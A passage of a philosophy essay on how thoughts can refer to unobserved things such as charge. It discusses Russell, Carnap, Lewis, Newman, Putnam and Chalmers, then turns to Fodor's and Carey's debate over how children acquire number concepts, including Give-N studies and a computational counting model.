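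For Russell, a person is acquainted with whatever she is directly aware of, and she knows by description a thing that she knows only as "the so-and-so". His example of the second kind of knowledge in *On denoting* (Russell 1905) is the centre of mass of the solar system at a given instant. Astronomers know a good deal about this definite point, but nobody has ever been acquainted with it. In *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description*, he gives an everyday example. A voter knows that the candidate with the most votes will win, though she may not know who that is.

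According to Wahl, in *Knowledge by description*, Russell restricted acquaintance to the immediate data of sense, memories and certain universals, excluding physical objects and other people. On this view, the girl is acquainted with a brightness in her visual field, but not with the flash in the sky. She thinks of the flash by description, perhaps as the cause of that brightness. She can think of charge in the same way, but needs a longer description. If Tyler Burge is right that perception represents bodies and their properties, her descriptions can start from the flash itself.

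Either way, she has to understand the relation that the description uses. "The cause of this brightness" picks something out for her only if she knows what causing is. If she knows this only by a further description, that description will contain another relation, which she must also understand. So Russell needs at least one relation that she grasps directly and that also holds among things she has never perceived.

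### Carnap's *Aufbau*

Rudolf Carnap tried to do without most of Russell's starting points. In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), he set out to define every term of science from a very small vocabulary. The version he developed furthest begins with one person's stream of consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, its basic elements are "elementary experiences", each of which is everything the person experiences at one moment, including colours, sounds and perhaps a queasy feeling. Carnap started from whole experiences rather than separate sensations because he took Gestalt psychologists to have found that the wholes come first.

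His only undefined descriptive term, "Er", stands for a relation between experiences. *x* Er *y* holds when the person recollects that the earlier experience *x* resembles *y* in some respect. To recover colours and sounds from this relation, Carnap proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Count two experiences as similar if they are identical or Er holds between them in either direction.
2. Form every largest class of experiences that are all similar to one another. If *a*, *b* and *c* all contain red, and *c* and *d* both contain the sound of a bell, the classes are {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*c*, *d*}. They can stand in for *red* and *bell*.
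3. Use a variant of this method to define exact qualities, such as one shade at one place in the visual field, and group these qualities into the different senses.
4. Identify sight as the sense whose qualities vary in five dimensions, two for place and three for hue, saturation and brightness.

Step 4 includes nothing about what seeing is like. Carnap thought people can communicate the structure of their experiences but not the felt quality, so he wanted all scientific statements to be about structure. He compared such statements to a railway map without names. A traveller could still work out which dot is which station by counting the lines that meet at each junction and the stops between junctions.

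Nelson Goodman found faults in steps 2 and 4 of the construction. Suppose someone experiences red together with a bell, then a bell with the smell of rain, then red with the smell of rain. Each experience resembles the other two, so step 2 puts all three in one class, although they have no single quality in common. Step 4 fails because a person has finitely many experiences and, on the standard definition, any finite space has dimension 0, so dimension can't distinguish sight from hearing. Hannes Leitgeb has since shown that a different notion of dimension and a different experiential basis avoid the problem with step 4.

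In 1951, W. V. Quine objected to Carnap's step from experience to the physical world. Carnap planned to assign colours from the visual field to points (*x*, *y*, *z*, *t*) in space and time. His rules required, for example, that colours travel along continuous paths, and that they change and move as slowly as possible. Quine thought this was a good sketch of what scientists do, but he denied that it was a definition. If Carnap had defined "red is at (*x*, *y*, *z*, *t*)", we could replace that sentence with one about elementary experiences. His rules only help us decide which sentences of this form to accept, given all our experience so far, and we may have to revise those decisions as we experience more. "Is at" therefore remains an additional undefined term.

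If Quine is right, Carnap's method can't translate a statement about a flash in the sky into statements about experiences, and the *Aufbau* fails as Carnap planned it. The experience-based account needs experience to help determine what thoughts are about, which doesn't require such translations. Carnap also described systems whose definitions begin with subatomic particles or points in space-time. He preferred to begin with experience because the order of definition then follows the order in which we come to know things.

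The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a repair, which is to define the assignment of colours by the rules themselves:

col = the function *f* such that *f* satisfies Carnap's rules.

This works only if exactly one function satisfies them. It also treats "is at" as a theoretical term.

### Defining "charge" by what charge does

Frank Ramsey proposed replacing a theory's new terms with variables, and David Lewis turned this into a method of definition in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). Lewis distinguishes the new terms a theory introduces from the old terms its audience already understands. An old term needn't describe anything observable, and it doesn't matter how people came to understand it.

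Suppose that the girl's teacher introduces "charge" with a theory of three clauses:

1. Rubbing a piece of amber with wool gives it charge.
2. A body that has charge attracts bits of straw because it has charge.
3. A spark between such a body and someone's finger takes the charge away.

Let *t* be the new term, "charge", and let *o* be all the old ones, such as "amber", "straw", "spark" and "because". The theory is then T(*t*, *o*). Replacing *t* with a variable gives the Ramsey sentence:

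∃*x* T(*x*, *o*).

In words, there is some property that amber gains when someone rubs it, that makes a body attract straw, and that a spark takes away. The girl can understand this sentence without having heard of charge. Lewis then defines the new term:

*t* = the *x* such that T(*x*, *o*).

Charge is the only property that does all three things. A theory that introduces several terms, such as "charge" and "current", can define them together in the same way.

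Carnap had used Ramsey's idea a little differently. He took the Ramsey sentence to be the theory's claim about the world and gave the meaning of the new term in a separate conditional, ∃*x* T(*x*, *o*) → T(*t*, *o*), which means that if anything plays the role, charge does. Carnap and Lewis agree when exactly one property plays it. If none does, Lewis holds that the term refers to nothing, while Carnap's conditional leaves open whether it refers to anything. If several do, Carnap lets the term name one of them without settling which. Lewis thought in 1970 that the term would again refer to nothing, because scientists can reasonably hope that only one thing fits their theory.

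More than one property fits the teacher's theory. Amber rubbed with wool becomes negatively charged, so *having charge* and *having negative charge* both satisfy all three clauses. She could exclude *having negative charge* by adding that glass rubbed with silk also has charge, since that glass is positively charged. Lewis points out that strengthening a theory reduces the risk that several things fit it but increases the risk that nothing does.

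The definition also explains how scientists can discover what charge is. Suppose they establish that only an imbalance between a body's electrons and protons does what the teacher described. The definition then implies that the body's charge is this imbalance, so they don't need a further hypothesis to identify the two.

This explains well how the girl can think about something that no experience presents, provided she can already think about amber, straw and sparks.

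### Newman's objection

A theory that described only structure might need hardly any old terms. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that structure is all we know of the unperceived world. When we hear notes of different pitch, for example, we can infer that their causes form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but not what that respect is. The mathematician Max Newman replied that this would leave us with almost no knowledge of that world.

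Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, starts from an exact definition. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other, and vice versa. A group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a suitable diagram of dots and lines. Now suppose someone claims that there is a relation *R* that gives the unperceived things in the world a structure *W*. We can derive the claim from the number of things:

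1. Let *W* be the structure of a diagram with *n* dots and some arrows between them, and let *A* be any collection of *n* things.
2. Pair each dot with a different thing in *A*.
3. Let *R* hold between two things exactly when an arrow runs between their dots.
4. *R* then gives *A* the structure *W*, whatever the things in *A* are.

Step 3 assumes that any set of ordered pairs is a relation, which was Russell's own definition.

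A shoe, the Moon and a piece of amber, for example, form 3 × 3 = 9 ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself. A relation either includes or omits each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations. Six of them put the three objects in order from first to last, and two others arrange them in a cycle. If one physicist claims only that some relation orders three unperceived things, and another claims only that some relation arranges them in a cycle, both are right about any three objects, including the shoe, the Moon and the amber.

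Russell might reply that he meant real relations, not arbitrary lists of pairs, but Newman answers that real relations are also easy to find. If we name four things *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, then *a* stands to each of the others in the real relation of having a name from a different alphabet. Russell would have to exclude such relations as unimportant. But if all we know about relations is which things they connect, we can't tell which are important.

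The objection doesn't apply in full to the theory of charge, whose Ramsey sentence still contains old terms. To see what these contribute, consider a weaker theory without "because", in which *X* can be any class of things:

∃*X* (all rubbed amber is in *X*, and everything in *X* attracts straw).

This is true if and only if all rubbed amber attracts straw. If there is such a class, every piece of rubbed amber belongs to it and therefore attracts straw. Conversely, if all rubbed amber attracts straw, the class of straw-attracting things serves as *X*. The girl could check this with amber and straw, without thinking about charge.

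*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) therefore warns against the idea that a Ramsey sentence states only how many things there are. The sentence about *X* is false if some rubbed amber fails to attract straw. Only the content that goes beyond the theory's fit with observation reduces to a condition on the number of things. Zahar (2004) similarly defends structural realism by arguing that the charge of triviality ignores the role of observation in science. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis denies that Newman shows even Russell's claims to be uninformative. But explaining thoughts about charge requires more than a successful summary of what amber does.

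The teacher gets more from her own theory, since its second clause contains the word "because". Belonging to the class of straw-attracting things doesn't explain why a body attracts straw, so that class doesn't satisfy the clause. Lewis allows "because" and "it is a law that" among the old terms, and he insists that an old term such as "bigger than" keeps its interpretation when we apply it to unobservable things. His method therefore requires that we can already refer to relations that extend to what we can't observe, as well as to things like amber. Newman came to much the same conclusion about Russell, arguing that to know more than the number of unperceived events, we must already understand what it is for two of them to be causally next to each other.

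### Putnam's argument

If "charge" depends on "because", we have to explain what gives "because" its reference. It is tempting to apply the same method to the whole language at once, so that no old terms remain. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this global descriptivism. Hilary Putnam had used it to argue that a theory which passes every possible test could not be false. In Lewis's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows:

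1. Our words refer to whatever makes our total theory true.
2. If the theory is consistent, it is true in some model, which is a set of objects with classes and relations for its words to stand for.
3. If the world contains enough things, we can pair the model's objects with things in the world and carry the classes and relations across.
4. Our total theory is then true of the world on this interpretation of its words.
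5. By the first premise, this interpretation is correct, so the theory is true.

The pairing in step 3 comes from Newman, whom Lewis credits with anticipating the argument. This pairing makes any consistent theory true unless the world contains too few things. Lewis finds this unbelievable and rejects the first premise, since something besides the truth of our theory must constrain what our words refer to.

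Putnam has an answer to every proposed constraint on reference. Suppose someone suggests that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam replies that she has only added a sentence about causes to her total theory, and "cause" is as open to reinterpretation as "cat". Lewis replies that the constraint is the causal relation itself. A correct interpretation has to assign to "cat" the things that actually cause its use, not just make the sentence about causes true. Putnam can keep challenging each word the proposer uses to describe the constraint, and she may never win the argument, but her description may still be correct.

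I think the distinction matters just as much for experience.

 

Lewis asks why Putnam exempts philosophers who believe in a direct mental grasp of things. It is hard to see why intuiting a cat with a sixth sense should fix reference better than seeing and hearing it. "I am acquainted with this" is one more sentence that Putnam could reinterpret. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can answer that an experience is not a sentence, but a causal theorist can say the same of the light that travels from the cat to the eye. Putnam's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer experience to causation as the starting point for reference.

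### Natural properties and founded relations

Lewis's own constraint comes from the things we refer to. Most classes are arbitrary, but a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. He proposes that the correct interpretation of a language best balances making people's total theory true with giving their words natural referents. The most natural properties are the fundamental physical ones, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to the fundamental ones.

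Requiring *X* to be natural helps with the weaker theory of amber. The class of straw-attracting things is then a poor candidate, since it includes vacuum cleaners, and the class of rubbed pieces of amber is not much better. The Ramsey sentence could now be false even if all rubbed amber attracts straw, so its content goes beyond the observations.

Lewis's constraint doesn't require experience, because charge would be a natural property even if nobody had ever experienced anything. But naturalness can't always settle what a term refers to. Positive and negative charge are presumably equally natural, so something else has to connect "negative" with rubbed amber and "positive" with rubbed glass. Lewis also concedes that undetached rabbit parts are only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all.

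Other philosophers doubt that such distinctions exist in nature. Van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism", and Putnam called the talk of elite classes "spooky". Lewis answers that physicists already think they are discovering which properties are fundamental. Williams (2005) agrees that there are independent reasons for the proposal but argues that it is severely limited.

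Carnap had proposed a similar constraint near the end of the *Aufbau*, where he tried to define even Er, his one remaining descriptive term, as the relation that satisfies some general truth about how experiences resemble one another. But he saw that exchanging experiences for one another would produce other relations that satisfy the same truth. He therefore required the relation to be "founded", meaning that the experiences it connects must have something in common that a person can experience.

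Carnap counted "founded" as a logical term, so that all of science would be about structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this, because "founded" has to distinguish between relations with the same structure, and a logical term can't. Carnap's proposal depends on experience more directly than Lewis's, but this makes it less useful for charge, because nobody can experience what two charged particles have in common. If we widen "founded" to cover every natural relation, it applies to charged particles, but experience no longer plays any part in the constraint.

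### Reference under a false theory

Saul Kripke and Putnam also argued that people can refer to things they describe wrongly. Kripke imagined that Kurt Gödel had stolen the incompleteness theorem from a man called Schmidt. Someone whose only belief about Gödel was that he proved the theorem would still refer to Gödel when she used his name, though her description of him fits Schmidt. Kripke's explanation is that people gave Gödel his name, others learned it from them, and a chain of such speakers connects her to him.

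Putnam made a similar case for scientific terms. He imagined Benjamin Franklin telling him that electricity is rather like a liquid that collects in clouds and flows to the ground as lightning. Franklin is partly wrong, but he is still talking about electricity, because electricity causes the effects he has in mind. In the same way, the girl's beliefs can be about charge even if she falsely thinks it consists of little spheres with plus signs.

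In 1913 Niels Bohr described electrons as moving around the nucleus in definite orbits, which physicists later gave up. If "electron" had referred only to something that fit all of Bohr's theory, it would have referred to nothing, and later physicists could not have corrected his beliefs about electrons. It is more plausible that the same particles caused the effects he and they were trying to explain, such as the bending of cathode rays in a magnetic field, and that "electron" referred to those particles all along.

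A purely causal theory of reference gives the wrong result for phlogiston. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning bodies release phlogiston, but burning bodies actually combine with oxygen. If "phlogiston" referred to whatever is responsible for burning, it might refer to oxygen, and the chemists would have been wrong only about which way it moves. Lewis takes it as obvious that there is no phlogiston. To get this result, a theory of reference must also give some weight to the description of phlogiston as something that burning bodies release.

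Lewis therefore prefers causal descriptivism, which puts the causal relation into the description. Someone who can't tell beeches from elms can think of beeches as the trees that are, in the right way, the source of her word "beech". A term refers to whatever fits its description best, provided it fits well enough. Electrons fit what Bohr believed about them well enough, but nothing fits the description of phlogiston well enough. Lewis doesn't say how to measure fit, however, so we seem to rely on our verdicts about electrons and phlogiston to decide what fits well enough.

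Sometimes two things come equally close. Lewis takes an example from Hartry Field, Isaac Newton's term "mass". In relativity theory, a body has a rest mass and a relativistic mass, which increases with its speed *v* (*c* is the speed of light):

relativistic mass = rest mass / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Newton's term "mass" has two candidate referents, rest mass and relativistic mass. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Newton thought that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. In 1970 Lewis held that such a term refers to nothing, but he later allowed that it refers equally to both candidates. The two have much in common, so this indeterminacy is far less serious than Putnam's.

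Theory change also bears on Ramsey sentences. Some philosophers infer that present theories will probably fail because past ones did. John Worrall answers that science has been right about mathematical structure. Mark Newman (2005), in *Ramsey Sentence Realism as an Answer to the Pessimistic Meta-Induction*, finds five problems with this answer and argues that a rival version by Pierre Cruse and David Papineau solves them all.

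Causal descriptivism still requires that we can already refer to causes, and Lewis warns that it can't answer Putnam, because a causal description is just more theory. In a genuine causal theory, the causal relation fixes reference whether or not anyone describes it. As *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007) explains, Field and Jerry Fodor hoped to specify this relation without using any notion of meaning, and then to explain what sentences mean by what their words refer to.

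Neither version requires the causal chain to pass through an experience. The chain could run from a charged body through an instrument to an unconscious state. Even a brain in a vat has some causal connections. Lewis suggests that its word "Vienna" might refer to the part of the computer program that causes it to use the word, and "charge" would presumably refer to another part.

### Anchors in experience

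Newman's positive proposal gives experience a larger role. He thought that we can infer only the structure of unperceived events, but that this structure is formed by a relation we know directly, which he called "causal proximity". We presumably learn this relation from experiences that are next to each other. If he is right, every description of something unperceived depends on a relation we first encountered in experience.

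Newman saw difficulties in this. The relation has to be general enough to hold between parts of an atom, although we know it only from our own experiences. If we can know this relation directly, it is hard to explain why we couldn't know other features of the unperceived world in the same way. The teacher's theory also requires the charge to make the straw move. The girl can see that the straw is near the amber, but David Hume denied that we ever perceive one thing making another happen.

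A Princeton dissertation, *Towards a Kantian Theory of Intentionality* (1994), accepts that thought requires experience but argues that the content of concepts also comes from the syntax of thought. If the girl thinks of a felt redness with a one-place predicate, as in "this is reddish", her thought might be about nothing more than her experience. A two-place predicate, as in "this looks reddish to me", has a place for something besides herself. The dissertation proposes that two-place predicates for phenomenal features allow us to form concepts of objects that exist independently of experience.

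But a second place in a predicate doesn't determine what belongs there. Here the dissertation relies on naive realism, the view that perception puts us in direct contact with objects. If that view is correct, experience can give the girl amber and straw to think about, but she still needs a theory to think about charge.

A tracking theorist can use the same definition of charge, provided that some causal relation in the world also fixes what "because" refers to. Someone who thinks that only experience can provide the starting points, amber and causation, has to show this for those two, because defining charge in terms of them requires no further experience.

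### Scrutability

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks something like the *Aufbau* can succeed without definitions. In *Constructing the World* (2012), he argues that a perfect reasoner who knew a small stock of basic truths could work out all the others. His *Glossary (for Constructing the World)* defines a sentence S as a priori scrutable from a class C if we can know "if C, then S" with justification independent of experience. The class has to be compact, which roughly means it must use a limited vocabulary and avoid tricks such as coding every truth into a single number.

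Chalmers's main base has four parts. P contains the truths of fundamental physics, and Q contains the truths about what experiences are like. I specifies where and when the thinker is, and T adds that there is nothing further beyond what the rest implies. His claim is that, for every truth M,

(P and Q and I and T) → M

is a priori.

Let M be the girl's thought that there was no lightning here last night. An ideal reasoner could use P to work out where there were electrical discharges, Q to learn what people saw, and I to identify the place and night the girl means. The reasoner would need T to rule out lightning that the other truths don't describe. The reasoner wouldn't need a definition of lightning in terms of physics or experience, so Quine's objection to Carnap doesn't apply. Similarly, people can often tell from a detailed story whether a character knows something, although philosophers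 have never agreed on a definition of knowledge.

Whether the base needs Q, the truths about experience, depends mainly on a dispute about consciousness. Chalmers argues that we can coherently conceive of a physical duplicate of our world in which nobody has any experiences. If he is right, truths about experience don't follow a priori from physics, and he can't leave them out of the base. A physicalist who thinks they do follow can do without Q. So even if Q is indispensable, this may be only because truths about experience are among the truths we have to derive, and it wouldn't follow that thoughts about charge get their content from experience.

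The earlier problem arises again for P. If P contains "charge" as a basic term, we still have to explain how that term refers. If we replace "charge" with a description of its role, Newman's objection applies unless the description keeps a term that isn't purely structural, such as "cause" or "law". Chalmers also defines a thesis closer to Russell's view, acquaintance scrutability, on which all truths are scrutable from truths that contain only "acquaintance expressions". These are basic indexicals, such as "I" and "now", and expressions whose reference doesn't vary with how the world turns out to be. Natural candidates for the second kind include words for numbers as well as words for felt qualities.

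Experience matters more for concepts that pick things out by how they look. Suppose the girl thinks of lightning as whatever looks like *that*. An ideal reasoner couldn't work out from physics alone which events she means, unless truths about how things look follow from physics. Her concept of charge depends on truths about how things look only if her concepts of amber, straw and sparks do.

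## How learners acquire concepts they could not express before

The girl's teacher defined "charge" in words the girl already understood. If David Lewis's method of definition works, she could have thought of charge before the lesson by using those words to describe what charge does. The lesson gave her a handy word and a reason to believe the property exists, but it didn't let her think anything she had no means of thinking before. Jerry Fodor argued more generally that learning can never expand what a person is able to think.

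### Fodor's argument

A primitive concept is one that the thinker doesn't build out of other concepts. Fodor published his argument that nobody learns new ones in 1975. The psychologist Susan Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, takes over a version by the philosopher Georges Rey, which runs roughly as follows:

1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
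2. A learner forms hypotheses by logically combining concepts she already has.
3. Simple words such as "dog", which have no meaningful parts, express concepts that we can't analyse as combinations of other concepts.
4. To learn *dog*, a child would therefore have to confirm a hypothesis that already contains *dog*, for example that "dog" applies to dogs.
5. So nobody learns *dog*, or any other concept of this kind.

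Fodor concluded that almost all such concepts are innate, which is hard to believe of *quark* or *democracy*. In 2008 he claimed that nobody learns complex concepts either. Margolis and Laurence reply in *Learning Matters* that he doesn't establish this, and that his own biological account of how people acquire concepts doesn't work.

Carey accepts the third premise and rejects the first two. One of her counterexamples is the indigo bunting, which migrates by the stars. The part of the sky that indicates north changes over thousands of years, so natural selection is unlikely to have given the bird an innate picture of the North Star. Instead, a nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars at the centre of the rotation. When researchers made a planetarium sky turn around a different point, the birds later treated that point as north. A nestling never compares Polaris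 with other candidates, so it learns without testing a hypothesis.

Fodor could answer that a stored pattern of stars isn't a concept. Carey agrees that it is probably closer to perception, but she thinks people acquire many concepts just as directly. Someone who sees her first kangaroo forms a concept that we could express as *the same kind as that animal*. She assumes that something causes the animal's structure and that others of its kind share the cause, and she is ready to revise any belief about what kangaroos look like. She couldn't have formed this concept just by combining the old concepts *same*, *kind* and *that*, because *that* can't pick out a kangaroo until she has come across one, or at least a picture of one.

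Another reply leaves the first premise in place and challenges Fodor's assumption that someone who tests a hypothesis must already have been able to form it. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, points out that people sometimes do by luck what they had no ability to do, such as opening a combination lock by turning the dial at random. If the mind generates hypotheses partly at random, a learner might hit on a new concept in the same way, which would remove the circularity. But if the process only recombines concepts the learner already has, it can't produce anything those concepts couldn't already express.

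### What infants bring to counting

Carey's main example is number. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argues that infants have core cognition, a set of innate systems that represent a few important things, such as objects, agents, causes and approximate number. Two of these systems relate to number.

The analog magnitude system represents roughly how many things there are. The activity of certain neurons grows with that number. The system's ability to distinguish two numbers depends on their ratio, so it can't distinguish 10 from 11. Rats, pigeons and newborn babies have it.

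Parallel individuation keeps track of a few things by creating a symbol in working memory for each. It represents three crackers as {cracker, cracker, cracker}, with no symbol for *three*. An infant can compare two such sets by pairing off their members, but she can't hold more than three things in mind this way.

Grammar also marks a few differences in number. English distinguishes "a cracker" from "crackers", and some languages have special forms for two or three things. But none of these resources can represent exactly seven. Studies found no sign of any other representation of number in the Pirahã of Amazonia, whose language has no count list, or in deaf people who live among people who count but never learned a count list themselves.

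### From the count list to "seven"

Psychologists measure what a child understands by number words with the Give-N task, which Karen Wynn introduced in 1990. *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities* describes a version with ten rubber ducks and a blue plate that serves as a pond. The experimenter asks the child to put one duck in the pond, and then to count and make sure. She asks for one more duck after each success, up to six, and one fewer after each failure. Carey and Barner, in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, call a child a "two-knower" if she gives two things on about two thirds of the requests for "two" and doesn't give two when asked for other numbers.

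Middle-class children in the United States go through these stages:

| Stage | Approximate age | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting | Soon after 2 | Says the words up to about "ten" and points at things while doing so |
| One-knower | From about 2 | Gives one thing, but a handful for any other number |
| Two-knower | 7 to 9 months later | Gives one or two |
| Three-knower, sometimes four-knower | Up to about 3½ | Gives up to three or four |
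| Cardinal-principle knower | 3½ to 4 | Counts out any number in her list |

The last stage takes its name from the principle that the last word in a correct count says how many things there are. The jump to it is what Carey wants to explain. Having spent well over a year on three or four words, the child masters the rest together. Carey proposes that it happens like this:

1. The child memorises the list and the routine of touching one thing per word. At this point, "one, two, three" means no more to her than "a, b, c" would. The words are placeholders, symbols that get whatever meaning they have from their relations to each other.
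2. Separately, she learns the first few number words with the help of parallel individuation. She stores a model of a pair, {*j*, *k*}, in long-term memory, and applies "two" to any set that she can pair off with it.
3. She notices that when she counts three things, she ends on the word that she already uses for three things.
4. This leads her to line up the order of the words with the order of sets that grow by one.
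5. She infers that each word in her list refers to sets with one more member than the word before it.

In symbols, the conclusion is that

if "*k*" refers to sets of *n* things, next("*k*") refers to sets of *n* + 1 things.

Carey calls this way of learning number words Quinean bootstrapping, after W. V. Quine. By the end of it, the child uses "seven" to mean exactly seven, which the child could not represent before. *Origins of Concepts* describes concept learning in general as pairing a new mental symbol with a new content. Carey's account is distinctive because the child has the symbol for a year or more before it gets its content.

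Language may matter even for the small sets in step 2. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children did better on a small-quantity task if they had learned a language earlier. Children who passed that task also had about five times the odds of being cardinal-principle knowers. This fits Carey's claim that children need the first few number words before they can work out the rest, though a correlation can't show that one causes the other.

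### Fran and Jan

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine three-year-old twins who can recite the words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both infer that the next word means one more. Fran then learns to count as we do, but a diabolical parent teaches Jan a different system. Jan calls ten cookies "none", eleven cookies "one" and twenty-one cookies "one" again. Her word for *n* cookies is always our word for

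*n* mod 10, the remainder after dividing *n* by 10.

Jan always follows the rule she inferred, moving to the next number word whenever someone adds a cookie, but her words repeat in a circle like the hours on a clock. She has only ten numbers, each of which comes after another, whereas there are infinitely many natural numbers and the first doesn't come after any other. So the inference in step 5 can't be what gives children the concept of a natural number.

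We could rule out Jan's system, and others like it, by adding three conditions:

1. The list has a first word, which never comes next after any word.
2. Two different words never have the same next word.
3. The list contains only words that we can reach from the first by repeatedly moving to the next.

But Richard Dedekind used these axioms to define the natural numbers in 1888. Rips and colleagues conclude that a child who has worked out the axioms already has the concept and no longer needs the inference.

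This problem differs from the familiar one that any evidence fits many hypotheses. At the time of the inference, "next" has no meaning for the twins after "nine". Neither has heard "ten" or Jan's use of "none", so they aren't choosing between two continuations of the list.

One possible answer is that the twins already have a test for sameness of number. Jan could try to pair off eleven cookies with one cookie, find ten left over, and refuse to use the same word for both. Rips and colleagues point out that children readily learn the days of the week, which also repeat in a cycle. But nobody uses "Tuesday" to say how many things there are, so a child could accept repeating day names and still find repeating number words strange. Whether three-year-olds apply the pairing test to sets as large as eleven is an empirical question.

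Carey responds by narrowing her claim. In her earliest papers, she said that the inference gives children their first representations of the integers. She now says that it gives them only the numbers in their short list, and that the general concept takes several more steps. About six months later, children connect the list with approximate magnitudes. After that they realise that there is no highest number, but they don't see whole numbers as a special case of rational numbers until late in elementary school, or even high school. The cyclic system doesn't undermine this narrower claim if "seven" already means exactly seven. But a child who has never had to say how many things are in a group of seventeen may not yet have ruled out that it is also "seven".

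### What children who can count still don't know

Psychologists can test Carey's fifth step. If children learn to count out sets because they have realised that the next number word means one more, then all cardinal-principle knowers, the children who can count out sets, should know this.

Early evidence was favourable. For *How Counting Represents Number* (2008), Barbara Sarnecka and Carey gave 73 children between two and four the Give-N task and then two new tasks. In one, the experimenter told the child how many toys were in a box, added one or two more, and asked which of two numbers was now in the box. Only the children who could give every number requested in the Give-N task seemed to understand that adding one toy means moving forward one word in the counting sequence.

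Later studies by David Barner and his colleagues made this look doubtful. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and Barner tested 84 cardinal-principle knowers and found that many didn't know that neighbouring words in their count list stand for numbers that differ by one. Rose Schneider and colleagues report in *Starting small* (2021) that children may know that "five" and one more is "six", but not that "twenty-five" and one more is "twenty-six", even when they can recite both words in order. Some children could do small additions like this before they could count competently, so they may have learned these sums case by case.

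Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, tested 100 children between four and seven on the rule that adding one object to a set gives the next number in the count. Children didn't apply the rule to all the numbers they could count to until they were about five and a half or six, about two years after learning to count out sets. Schneider and colleagues confirmed the age in *What counts*, with 136 children between three and a half and six. Children did better if they had mastered the rules for producing new number words, such as following "thirty" with "thirty-one", and if they had practised sums like "five plus one". Still, even those who knew the rule well had trouble expressing it as arithmetic. In *Counting to Infinity*, children who knew how to produce new number words were more likely to believe that numbers never end.

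By contrast, Wege, Gilmore and Inglis, in *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function*, found that some children who were not yet cardinal-principle knowers understood how to build up a number by repeatedly adding one, but only for the few number words whose meanings they knew. Carey's fourth step requires this knowledge. Together, the studies suggest that children grasp the pattern in the first few numbers but take much longer than Carey thought to extend it to the rest.

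Carey has changed her account in response. In the paper with Barner, she allows that a child who has just become a cardinal-principle knower may be following a "blind procedure" that produces the right number of ducks without the child understanding why. The child already has the number words but must still learn how the procedure guarantees that two sets are equal, and how it is connected with adding one. Historically, people seem to have understood matching before they had number words. They matched things with fingers or stones, knowing that this would show whether two sets were equal, and then named the results. For example, some speakers of Hup, in the Amazon region, have a word for five that literally means "one-hand".

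Children show a similar lag in learning that later number words stand for larger numbers. In *Children acquire the later-greater principle after the cardinal principle* (2014), Le Corre tested children who had recently learned to count out sets, and concluded that they could compare words such as "six" and "ten" only if they had connected those words with approximate magnitudes. Urvi Maheshwari and Barner (2026) concluded instead that children learn this principle from the relation of each number to the next.

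A four-year-old who puts seven ducks in the pond when asked, but can't say whether seven is more than six, has at best part of the concept *seven*. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge Language and Number*, warns against using understanding of the verbal list to test whether someone has any number concepts. Children obviously learn number words, so this test would make it true by definition that they also learn the concepts.

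### A program that learns to count

In 2012 Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model that learns to count in just the way Fodor said all learning must work. The model starts with 15 primitive operations, including tests for whether a set has one, two, three or four members, a way to remove a member from a set, and the ability to find the next word in the list. It also has recursion, which allows a procedure to use itself as one of its steps. The researchers gave it sets of one to ten things together with the right words, with small numbers far more common, as they are in parents' speech. It combined its primitives into more than 11,000 hypotheses, and preferred short ones that fitted the data and avoided recursion. Eventually it arrived at this procedure:

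count(*S*) = "one", if *S* has one member;

count(*S*) = next(count(*S* without one of its members)), otherwise.

Given three ducks, the procedure removes one at a time until a single duck is left, and returns "one". It then moves forward one word in the counting sequence for each duck it removed, and ends on "three". Before finding this procedure, the model went through one-knower, two-knower and three-knower stages, much as children do.

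If children learn in this way, they can acquire impressive new abilities without gaining expressive power, because the model's 15 primitives could express the procedure from the start. Carey objects that nobody has shown that three-year-olds have such powerful logic available, and that the model works with only a few relevant primitives when children know many other things. She also points out that the model learns each word independently, so it could in principle discover the general procedure without learning "one", "two" and "three". On her account, those words are essential to the process.

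Some experimental evidence supports her last objection. In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues cite evidence that extra practice with counting one to three things helps children become cardinal-principle knowers. Piantadosi's model predicts no benefit for three-knowers, who already know those words. Das and colleagues' model predicts a benefit, because practice helps the learner notice that two steps in the counting list match two additions of one thing. The model can then treat the number words as a new type of symbol and define "five" as one more than "four" without having to picture five things.

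Fodor could raise the same objection to the model that Das and colleagues present as an answer to him. The model searches among 75 possible systems of representation, including the one that children end up with. It also starts with a general ability to define recursive data types. So the model gives a better account of when children make the discovery, but it doesn't show that they discover something their earlier resources couldn't have expressed.

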